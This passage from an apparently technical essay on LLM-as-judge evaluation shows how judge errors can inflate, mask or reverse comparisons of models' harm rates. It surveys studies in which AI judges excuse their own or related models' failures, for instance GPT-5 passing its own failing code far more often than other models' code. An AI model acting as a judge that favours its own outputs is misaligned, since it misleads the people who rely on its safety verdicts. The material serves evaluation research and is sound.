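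*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs per prompt instead of stopping at the first, because this raises the chance that at least one is truly harmful. The number of samples also matters, because a harmless model sampled 1,000 times would yield about ten flags at a false positive rate f of 1%. Requiring at least three flags in 100 samples instead of one would cut the chance of a false failure from 63% to 8% if the errors were independent, but would help less on prompts that the judge consistently misclassifies.

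### Expert review of flagged outputs

The main remedy is to have experts read every flagged output and count only the harms they confirm. If the experts make no mistakes, this removes the false positives, and each model's confirmed rate is Se·p. In the running example the confirmed rates are 1.8% and 0.9%, and their ratio is 2 again.

With true rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, review also cuts the number of outputs the evaluator needs from about 422,000 per model to about 26,000. The experts would read about 1,100 flagged outputs from the two models together and confirm about 70. But they would have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags, false positives would still add 0.02 percentage points to each model's measured rate, and the measured ratio would be 1.82 instead of 2.

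Most flags turn out to be false positives when people review them. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the judges that MagicSchool uses to check its AI products for schools. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, 21 judges that each looked for a different kind of failure raised 4,002 flags. The team dismissed some with fixed rules, had people assess the rest, and confirmed 24, or 0.6%. It then rewrote the instructions to reserve flags for clear failures, changed some of the judge models, and for most judges required several repeated runs to agree before a flag counted. The new versions raised 88 flags on the same cases, and human reviewers confirmed 43. An evaluator who still has too many flags to read can review a random sample of each model's flags and multiply that model's flagged rate by the share confirmed.

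Reviewing flagged outputs cannot recover harmful ones that the judge passed. The increase from 24 to 43 confirmed failures suggests that MagicSchool's original judges had missed some, although the team checked the two sets of flags differently and had also changed the instructions. The new judges caught all 570 deliberately severe failures that Rohlfs and colleagues tested them on, but this does not show how many milder failures they miss. Similarly, the human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* does not show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed, because annotators labeled only outputs which that judge had flagged.

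If the judge misses the same share of each model's harmful outputs, the ratio of confirmed harm rates equals the true ratio. Otherwise, it equals the true ratio multiplied by SeA/SeB, where SeA and SeB are the shares of model A's and model B's harmful outputs that the judge catches. If the judge catches 90% of A's harmful outputs and 60% of B's, and the two models are equally harmful, A would appear 1.5 times as harmful as B even after review removes every false positive.

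The counts from Wan and colleagues include an example of each kind of error. They tested Llama-2 and Llama-3 on 520 prompts each, and the human labels showed little difference between the models. The table shows what would remain if experts reviewed the flags and agreed with those labels.

| Responses counted as harmful | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 22 | 26 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier, before review | 18 | 40 |
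| OpenAI's moderation classifier, after review | 7 | 6 |
| HarmBench classifier, before review | 23 | 10 |
| HarmBench classifier, after review | 17 | 10 |

OpenAI's classifier made Llama-3 look more than twice as harmful as Llama-2, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Reviewing the flagged responses would remove those false positives and nearly all of the gap. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more harmful because it missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful responses, mostly fake news and fake reviews, but only 5 of Llama-2's 22. Reviewing the responses it flagged would leave most of that gap.

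To find such misses, experts also have to read outputs that the judge passed, which takes far more work when harm is rare. In the running example, a random sample of 500 passed outputs from model A would contain about one missed harm.

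## Judge error that differs between models

When a judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the output, the judge can exaggerate the difference between two models, hide it or reverse it. The result depends on each model's signed error, b (its flagged rate minus its true harm rate). Subtracting B's flagged rate from A's gives

flagged difference = (pA − pB) + (bA − bB).

The flagged difference is therefore wrong by exactly bA − bB, where each model has its own values in the formula

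b = f·(1 − p) − (1 − Se)·p.

A judge that overstates both models' harm rates by two points does not change the difference between them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, use the same formula under the name "judge bias" and note that this bias does not change rankings if it is the same for every model.

Even when the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, its signed errors differ unless the true harm rates are equal. In the running example, the signed error is +1.76 points on A and +1.88 points on B. The error on A is smaller because A has more harmful outputs for the judge to miss and fewer harmless ones for it to flag by mistake. The difference between the signed errors, −0.12 points, is the amount by which the measured difference in harm rates shrinks, from 1.00 to 0.88 points.

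### Inflation, masking and reversal

The table below keeps sensitivity at 0.90 and the true harm rates at 2% and 1%, and changes only the false-positive rates.

| | f on A | f on B | Flagged rate of A | Flagged rate of B | Flagged difference | bA − bB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.76% | 2.88% | +0.88 | −0.12 |
| Inflation | 3.0% | 1.0% | 4.74% | 1.89% | +2.85 | +1.85 |
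| Masking | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.76% | 3.77% | −0.01 | −1.01 |
| Reversal | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.78% | 3.87% | −1.09 | −2.09 |

Inflation makes the measured difference nearly three times its true size. Masking makes the models look equally harmful, and labeling more outputs would not reveal that A is worse. With reversal, a larger sample makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. At 10,000 outputs per model, the reversed difference is about 4.3 standard errors from zero.

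### Why small gaps in specificity matter so much

When harm is rare, a difference in specificity distorts the comparison far more than an equally large difference in sensitivity. A one-point increase in the judge's false-positive rate on a model raises the model's flagged rate by 1 − p points, where 1 − p is the share of its outputs that are harmless, while a one-point increase in sensitivity raises it by only p points. For model A, these increases are 0.98 and 0.02 points.

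A gap of 0.9 points in specificity is therefore enough to erase the difference between A's and B's flagged rates. For sensitivity alone to erase it, the judge's sensitivity on A would have to fall from 90% to 46%. Raising its sensitivity on B would not be enough, because even if the judge caught every harmful output from B, B's flagged rate would rise only to 2.98%, still below A's 3.76%.

If the true rates were 0.2% for A and 0.1% for B, a specificity gap of 0.09 points would erase the difference, but sensitivity on A would still have to fall to 46% to have the same effect. That figure depends on the ratio of the true rates, not on how rare the harm is. Unequal sensitivity therefore matters more when the two models' true rates are close. If A's true rate were 2.0% and B's 1.8%, a fall in sensitivity on A from 90% to 81% would erase the difference.

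In vaccine simulations by Eusebi and colleagues with perfect specificity, a five-point gap in sensitivity between vaccinated and unvaccinated people moved the median odds ratio up by 9% or down by 4%, depending on which group had the higher sensitivity. When specificity was 0.99 in both groups, false positives changed the odds ratio more than that gap did, even when the two effects were in opposite directions.

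### When the sign reverses

If A is truly more harmful, the expected flagged difference has the wrong sign whenever bB − bA is larger than pA − pB. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits the flagged difference in a way that shows where such a reversal comes from. In the notation used here,

flagged difference = JB·(pA − pB) + (SeA − SeB)·pA + (fA − fB)·(1 − pA).

The term with JB is the true difference, shrunk by the judge's J on model B. The other two terms come from unequal sensitivity and unequal false-positive rates. If JB is positive, the measured difference has the wrong sign when the sum of those two terms has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in magnitude than the shrunken difference. In the reversal row above, the three terms are 0.87, 0 and −1.96 points, which add up to −1.09.

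The JB term approaches zero as two models become equally harmful, but the other terms don't necessarily. Judge error can therefore most easily reverse comparisons between similar models, such as a model and its immediate successor.

A chart can show these outcomes as regions, with the judge's false-positive rate on B on the horizontal axis and its rate on A on the vertical axis. In the running example, two parallel lines rising at about 45 degrees separate the regions. The judge inflates the difference above the upper line, shrinks it but keeps the right sign between the lines, and reverses it below the lower line. If the false-positive rate on B is 2%, for example, the judge inflates the difference when the rate on A is above 2.12% and reverses it when the rate on A is below 1.10%.

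Masking occurs in a strip on both sides of the lower line, where the flagged difference is too small to detect (less than about half a point with 10,000 outputs per model). The points where the two false-positive rates are equal lie between the lines, close to the upper one. The vertical distance between the lines roughly equals the true difference, which is 1.02 points here. At true rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, the distance would be only 0.1 points, so almost any inequality in the false-positive rates would inflate or reverse the flagged difference.

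Epidemiologists have drawn similar charts. *The existence of standard-biased mortality ratios due to death certificate misclassification* (Deckert, 2016) studied ethnic German men who had moved to Germany from the former Soviet Union. Their death rate from cardiovascular disease appeared to be 0.82 times that of the general population. Deckert varied the sensitivity and specificity of death certificates between 0.70 and 0.85 for people aged 70 and over, and plotted the resulting bias as a surface. The bias was always toward a ratio of 1 when the errors were the same in both populations, but it could go in either direction when they differed. In one extreme scenario with differing errors, the true ratio was 1.16. Deckert still thought the men's cardiovascular mortality was probably lower, because most studies of these migrants had found lower mortality overall.

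### Equal accuracy does not prevent the problem

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still bias a comparison between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with jailbreaks. Half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

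These figures imply that the judge has Se 0.76 and f 0.16 on one system, and Se 0.90 and f 0.30 on the other. Youden's J is 0.60 on both, so checking that J is equal would not have caught the problem either. The judge is stricter with one system than the other, and neither accuracy nor J measures strictness. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case where earlier researchers found that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a successful attack, but rarely made that mistake on other models.

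Dorner and colleagues calculate that if a judge agrees with the reference labels on a share r of each model's outputs, its ranking of two models is certain to be right only when their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). With 99% agreement, the rates must differ by more than two percentage points. The judge in the running example agrees with the reference labels about 97.9% of the time, so its ranking would be guaranteed only for differences of more than about four points. This is a worst case, and most judges will do better, but an evaluator who knows only the agreement rate can't tell how much better.

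Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can rank a whole group of models in reverse order. Suppose the judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions and marks a model wrong whenever the model's answer differs from its own. If every model is correct wherever the judge is, the judge marks each further correct answer wrong, and the best model ranks last. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a milder version of this in real data, where judges underestimated the accuracy of models that were more accurate than the judges themselves. The paper advises measuring the error separately for each model-judge pair.

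### Reversals between real models

Li found that AI judges inflated or reversed the gap between two models on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The reference label for each conversation depends on whether the agent left the customer database in the correct state, so it measures task success, not harm. On retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9.0 percentage points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of the four judges inflated this gap to between 11.3 and 21.1 points. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 24.1), so a developer relying on it would have confidently chosen the worse agent.

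Part of the reversal arose because the agents differed in how often they broke one rule. The test's policy forbids an agent to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, but breaking this rule doesn't affect the reference label. Claude broke it in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations. Some of the judge errors counted here therefore arose because the judge and the reference label used different definitions of success.

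Such confident reversals were not typical. Li also had three judges assess 20 pairs of coding-agent versions, for 60 comparisons, and checked their assessments against tests that ran the code. On average, the judges' estimates of the change from the older version to the newer one were 2.8 points more favorable than the test results. The judges got the direction wrong in 11 comparisons, but simulated judges with equal error on each task did so about as often, because many of the true differences were small. No judge found a significant decline where the tests had found a significant improvement. In eight comparisons, however, a judge found a significant improvement where the tests found no significant one. In two of these, judges estimated improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points for the same pair of versions, although the tests measured a change of −0.4 points.

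Other researchers have found reversals too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a model that was 4.8 points more accurate on biology questions appeared at least 11 points less accurate. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents tested with simulated users, the best single judge put 27 of 87 pairs (31%) in the wrong order when the agents in each pair were nearly equal in quality.

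Adding judges does not reliably help. Averaging four judges in *GAUGE* also gave 27 wrong pairs, because the judges tended to misorder the same pairs. On tau-bench, the judges' errors partly offset each other. When Li counted a conversation as a success only if at least three of the four judges accepted it, the error in the retail comparison was just 0.5 points. Combining judges helps when some judges' errors favor one model and other judges' errors favor the other, and an evaluator needs reference labels to check this.

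### Crayton's audit of a comparison

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) examines one judge-based comparison in detail. It compares prompts rather than models, but the same identity applies, with two prompt conditions in place of models A and B. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under six prompt conditions. Some prompts asked the model to reconsider, while others pressed it to accept that the invented thing was real. An automatic judge labeled whether each response made an unsupported factual claim. It used fixed rules and sent ambiguous responses to the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

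Crayton checked the judge's labels on 288 responses, 48 from each condition, against labels from another AI model, Mistral Large 3. The judge's overall F1 was 0.916. The table shows its errors by condition.

| Condition | Responses with no unsupported claim | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 21 | 7 | 33.3% | +14.6 points |
| Soft cue | 38 | 1 | 2.6% | −4.2 points |
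| Neutral | 25 | 1 | 4.0% | +2.1 points |
| Existence | 32 | 3 | 9.4% | +4.2 points |
| Confidence | 28 | 5 | 17.9% | +10.4 points |
| Authority | 20 | 1 | 5.0% | +2.1 points |

The six false-positive rates range from 2.6% to 33.3%, but the counts are small, and a statistical test did not reject the possibility that all the rates were equal (p = 0.105). Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates would take about 292 responses per condition that contain no unsupported claim. By the same approximation, detecting the 0.9-point gap that hides the difference between models A and B would take about 4,600 harmless outputs from each model.

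Crayton's stronger evidence comes from a second audit, which tested the comparison directly. It gave each of 300 model-question pairs the same four follow-up prompts. Two AI raters, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, labeled all 1,200 responses. The table shows how much more often the models made unsupported claims under one prompt than under another.

| Comparison | Automatic judge | Mistral Large 3 (95% interval) | MiniMax M3 |
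|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-only minus Neutral | +9.3 points | +2.3 (−3.2 to 7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus Neutral | +11.3 points | +7.0 (2.1 to 11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus Existence×Directness | −16.3 points | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

The Neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider, and the Certainty-only prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The difference between them was 9.3 points according to the automatic judge and 2.3 points according to the AI raters. The judge overstated the difference by 7.0 points relative to Mistral Large 3, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. The seemingly clear effect of the prompt could have been no effect. The other two comparisons kept their direction, and none of the three reversed.

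Crayton had no human labels. The two AI raters disagreed on 4.75% of the 1,200 responses, but they could also have made the same mistakes. The conclusion about the Certainty-only prompt is sensitive to such mistakes, since changing seven of the 600 labels behind it could reduce the 2.3-point difference to zero. The audit therefore shows that the automatic judge and the raters disagreed by different amounts under different prompts, but it cannot establish the true size of any effect.

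### A protocol for checking a comparison

Crayton proposes checking each headline comparison separately, in seven steps:

1. Before seeing the results, define the positive label, the two conditions and the cases that the claim covers. Also decide how large an error in the difference would be acceptable.
2. Draw a representative or balanced sample from both conditions, and keep any sample of deliberately hard cases separate.
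3. Have two raters label a shared set of responses without seeing the hypotheses or the judge's labels, and report how often they disagree.
4. Publish the judge's errors for each condition, not just a pooled score.
5. Calculate the difference on identical cases from the judge's labels and again from the raters' labels, with a confidence interval for the discrepancy.
6. Decide what to do with the comparison, using the four checks below.
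7. Repeat the validation when the prompts, judge, models or raters change.

The warning about hard cases comes from Crayton's data, where the same judge had an F1 of only 0.669 on 550 responses chosen largely because they were difficult. Such a sample is useful for finding failures but does not show how often they occur in the full test.

The four checks in step 6 are whether both conditions measure the same thing, whether the audit measured errors separately in each condition, whether its sample represents the cases that the claim covers, and whether the difference persists on identical cases. The researcher can keep a comparison that passes all four. If the comparison fails the strict rule set in advance but passes a weaker one, such as keeping the same sign, the researcher qualifies the claim. If a reliable audit on identical cases contradicts the claim, the researcher rejects it. If the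 researcher cannot answer the question from the audit, they set the comparison aside, which Crayton calls quarantine.

Crayton set aside the comparison between the Authority and Existence prompts because the Existence prompt allowed the model to answer hypothetically. Even by the main rater's labels, models made unsupported claims 15 percentage points more often under the Authority prompt, but the two prompts set different tasks. A comparison of two models would have the same problem if only one of them was told to treat every request as fiction.

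The audit on identical cases took 2,400 ratings, and unsupported claims were common, appearing in 40% of responses even under the Neutral prompt. An evaluator would learn much less about a rare harm from an audit of the same size. With 300 shared prompts, the evaluator could expect about six harmful outputs from model A and about three from model B.

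## Judges that favour their own outputs

A judge's error rates can differ between two models because one of them is the judge itself or a related model. In harm labeling, self-preference means that a judge misses a larger share of its own harmful outputs than of other models', so its sensitivity is lower on its own outputs. It may also raise fewer false alarms on its own harmless outputs. Family preference is the same pattern for models related to the judge, and it can arise whenever a developer uses one of its own models as the judge.

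A judge can also flag its own outputs less often because they are harmful less often, which leaves its sensitivity unchanged. General leniency isn't self-preference either, since a lenient judge misses many harmful outputs from every model. Flagged rates alone cannot distinguish self-preference from these explanations. In the tau-bench reversal described earlier, for example, an OpenAI judge rated an OpenAI agent above a better Anthropic one. A rule about tool use explained part of this apparent family preference.

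### Twelve judges and their own failures

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models from five families write outputs and then judge them all, deciding whether each met a yes-or-no criterion. On two of the three benchmarks, a program could check the judge's answer. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems, for which the researchers used 5,685 tests of whether the code works. The third, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and human-written criteria, many of them subjective. No program can check these, so the researchers used the majority vote of five AI judges as the reference label.

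They calculated a self-preference ratio for each judge as follows:

1. Take all the criteria that a model's outputs failed, according to the reference label.
2. Find the share of these that the judge wrongly marked as met. If "failed" is the positive label, this share is the judge's miss rate, 1 − Se.
3. Calculate the miss rate on the judge's own outputs, and the average miss rate on models from other families.
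4. Divide the first rate by the second.

A ratio of 1 means the judge excuses its own failures as often as those of unrelated models. The table gives each judge's ratios with 95% intervals.

| Judge | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench | Ratio on IFEval | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | Ratio on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
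| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |
| Qwen 3 30B | 79% | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
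| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges clearly favored their own outputs. The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven ratios are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B are statistically significant, partly because strong models fail so few criteria. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for example, is based on 7 wrong passes among 32 failures.

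On HealthBench, six judges favoured their own outputs and four, including both Llama models, were harsher on their own. GPT-oss-120B's ratio of 1.00 is misleading because it was one of the five models whose votes set the reference label. When Pombal and colleagues left its family out of the vote, its ratio rose to 1.26.

They also calculated how far each judge's HealthBench scores for a model were from the reference, relative to that judge's average error. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. But Gemma 3 4B also scored GPT-5 too low by 12.5 points, so a judge's errors can differ greatly between two models even when it wrote neither model's outputs.

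### How a 97% accurate judge can have a ratio of 20

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 LiveCodeBench tests that its own code failed. This miss rate of 38.0% is about 20 times its average of 1.9% on unrelated models. These mistakes barely lower its overall accuracy, because they are only 0.2% of the about 68,000 test results it judged from the twelve models.

The ratio is large mainly because GPT-5 made few mistakes on other models' code. GPT-oss-120B missed 19.9% of its own failures and 3.3% of unrelated models' failures, while Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 38.0% and 22.3%. The gaps are similar, at 17 and 16 percentage points, but the ratios are 6.0 and 1.7. Readers therefore need both miss rates to interpret a self-preference ratio.

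Making a judge more accurate can raise its ratio. On IFEval, high reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92% and its ratio from 0.98 to 1.63.

### Self-preference or difficult questions?

Strong models mostly fail on hard problems, and a judge that cannot solve a problem may miss errors in answers to it. Such a judge would often mark its own wrong answers as correct even if it had no bias toward its own outputs.

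Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation on judges that choose the better of two answers. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competing answer, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer, also worse than the competing one, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. They counted only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second as self-preference.

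Over 37,448 evaluation pairs, this excess was 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. On an instruction-following test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote of 39.1%, but only 6.8 percentage points of that were excess. About half of the experiments still showed significant self-preference, and Qwen2.5 72B had an excess of 19.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

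Pombal and colleagues' ratio compares a judge's errors on its own outputs with its errors on other models' outputs, but the two sets of outputs may have failed different tests. They therefore repeated the calculation on 209 LiveCodeBench tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own failing code as Sonnet's (95% interval 3.1 to 12.8). Since both models failed the same tests, test difficulty alone cannot explain the gap. But GPT-5 may have missed its own bugs because it repeated the misunderstandings that caused them, and caught Sonnet's because they came from different mistakes.

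The bias in a comparison of harm rates depends only on the judge's error rates on each model, whatever causes the errors. But the cause affects which remedy will work. For example, hiding which model wrote an output will not help if the judge repeats a misunderstanding it had when writing that output.

### Adjusting for quality

When no program can check the outputs, researchers need another way to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Leaving aside an adjustment for the quality under assessment, such as helpfulness, their regression is

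judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + own-output bonus + family bonus.

The own-output bonus applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family bonus only when a related model did. In their illustration, the slope is 0.8, the own-output bonus is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If humans score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other.

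They applied the method to 5,364 answers from nine models, each rated by three people. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings predicted, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by only about 0.02, roughly the size of the bias. The method assumes that the human scores capture quality, so if they miss some real advantage of the judge's own answers, the regression counts it as bias.

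*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) instead compared different judges on the same outputs. Judges from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) made 9,312 judgments, choosing between responses from every pair of families. No judge assessed its own responses, so the study measures family preference. The table shows the average share of comparisons that Qwen and Yi won.

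| | Qwen's responses | Yi's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Win share with own family's judge | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Average win share that this judge gave other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Average win share with the other families' judges | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Gap between families, same judge | +16.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Gap between judges, same family | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favor their own families equally when both are compared on the same family's responses. Comparing families under the same judge instead makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, but only because Qwen's responses were better. When judges were compared on the same responses, self-preference was positive for all four families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaging 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Adjusting for human preferences on a subset of the comparisons did not reduce this effect,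 but accounting for how predictable each response's text was to the judge reduced it by 61%, which suggests that familiarity may explain much of it.

An evaluator comparing harm rates can use a similar design by having a judge from each model's family label the same outputs. If J is positive for both judges and they disagree about which model is more harmful by more than chance would explain, at least one judge's error rates depend on the model. The evaluator still needs reference labels to find out which.

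### Hiding authorship from the judge

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied the effect of telling judges who wrote something. To remove differences in writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and do this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality.

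When the judges were not told who had made each selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for selection quality and each judge's severity, Chae and colleagues still found a self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

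They then told each judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either its own or another language model's. Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when told the selections were their own, whether or not this was true. All ten judges showed this pattern. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

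Evaluators should therefore remove model names from what a judge sees, along with phrases such as "your previous answer". This won't remove all self-preference. Pombal and colleagues' prompts did not name the author, yet many of the judges still favored their own outputs. Pombal and colleagues also asked nine open-weight judges to guess which outputs were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the combined self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judges recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. Judges can identify the author of a full-length output from its wording and style, which they could not do with Chae and colleagues' story selections.

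Changing the judge's instructions may also help. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested judges on responses that two other AI judges had rated nearly equal in quality. Asking the judges to compare the responses on one criterion at a time, instead of overall, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

### Panels drawn from several families

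A panel of judges from different families can outvote a judge that favors itself. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, and recalculated the self-preference ratios on LiveCodeBench. In the table, the panel's ratio is its miss rate on a model's outputs divided by the average miss rate on outputs of models from other families.

| Outputs written by | Ratio when the model judges itself | Ratio when the panel judges it |
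|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 (3.64–4.69) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 (1.11–1.48) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 (0.80–1.11) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 (0.34–0.48) |

The panel greatly reduced GPT-5's advantage but still missed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models. It missed Gemma's failures less than half as often as those of unrelated models. These differences probably come partly from how hard each model's failures are to spot, since GPT-5 has only one of the five votes. But the panel's sensitivity depends on the model being judged, so its errors are differential.

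It is less clear whether a panel needs judges from several model families or just accurate judges. Pombal and colleagues analyzed 2,497 possible panels, but they tried to predict the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of the panel's vote.

An unbalanced panel can also introduce family preference. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. An evaluator comparing two developers' models can avoid this by using judges from neither family. Including one judge from each is riskier, because their preferences cancel only if they are equally strong.

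### From a self-preference ratio to harm rates

These studies measured correctness, quality or preference, and none asked judges to label single outputs as harmful. Spiliopoulou and colleagues deliberately avoided potentially harmful prompts. The closest evidence comes from HealthBench's negative criteria, which describe things a response should not do. A judge that overlooks such a fault makes the same kind of error as one that misses a harmful output. Self-preference was slightly stronger on these criteria than on positive ones (odds ratio 1.08, 95% interval 1.01 to 1.16), although the reference label was again a vote of AI judges.

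Suppose that miss rates measured on code carry over to harm labels. Suppose also that 2% of model A's outputs and 1% of model B's are truly harmful, and that the judge belongs to A's family and has a false-positive rate of 2% on both models. The second row below applies Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio of 1.78 to a judge that misses 10% of B's harmful outputs. The last two rows use the miss rates of GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick on LiveCodeBench.

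| Judge | Miss rate on A | Miss rate on B | Self-preference ratio | Flagged difference | Ratio of A to B after expert review of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | +0.88 points | 2.00 |
| With Sonnet's ratio | 17.8% | 10% | 1.78 | +0.72 points | 1.83 |
| With GPT-5's miss rates | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | +0.24 points | 1.26 |
| With Maverick's miss rates | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.00 points | 1.06 |

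Maverick's miss rates distort a comparison of harm rates more than GPT-5's do, even though its self-preference ratio is far smaller. The number of outputs a judge flags depends on how many harmful ones it catches. A judge with Maverick's miss rates catches only 22% of A's harmful outputs and 42% of B's, while one with GPT-5's catches 62% and 98%. An evaluator therefore needs the judge's sensitivity on each model to predict the effect on a comparison. GPT-5's ratio could not apply to a judge that misses 10% of B's harmful outputs, because it would imply a miss rate of about 200% on A.

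Like any gap in sensitivity, modest self-preference matters more when the models' true rates are close. If the true rates were 2.0% for A and 1.8% for B, the judge with Sonnet's ratio would measure a difference of only 0.02 points. If the judge belonged to B's family instead, self-preference would make A look worse relative to B. When a developer uses its own judge to compare two of its models, family preference affects both, but not necessarily equally. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 missed 38% of its own failures and about 22% of the failures of GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model.

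The self-preference ratio also leaves out false alarms, which matter more than misses when harm is rare. If the judge with Sonnet's ratio wrongly flagged 1% of A's harmless outputs and 2% of B's, the measured difference would be −0.26 points, and the judge would rank the model related to it as safer.

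## Length, wording and refusal style

A judge's error rates can differ between two models even when the judge is related to neither. This happens when a surface feature unrelated to harm, such as an opening apology, affects the judge's verdicts and appears more often in one model's outputs than in the other's.

### Averaging over styles

Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful outputs that do not open with an apology, but only 60% of those that do. Suppose also that 10% of model A's harmful outputs and 60% of model B's open with one. The judge's sensitivity on each model is the average of the two figures, weighted by how common each style is among that model's harmful outputs:

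Se on A = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915

Se on B = 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74.

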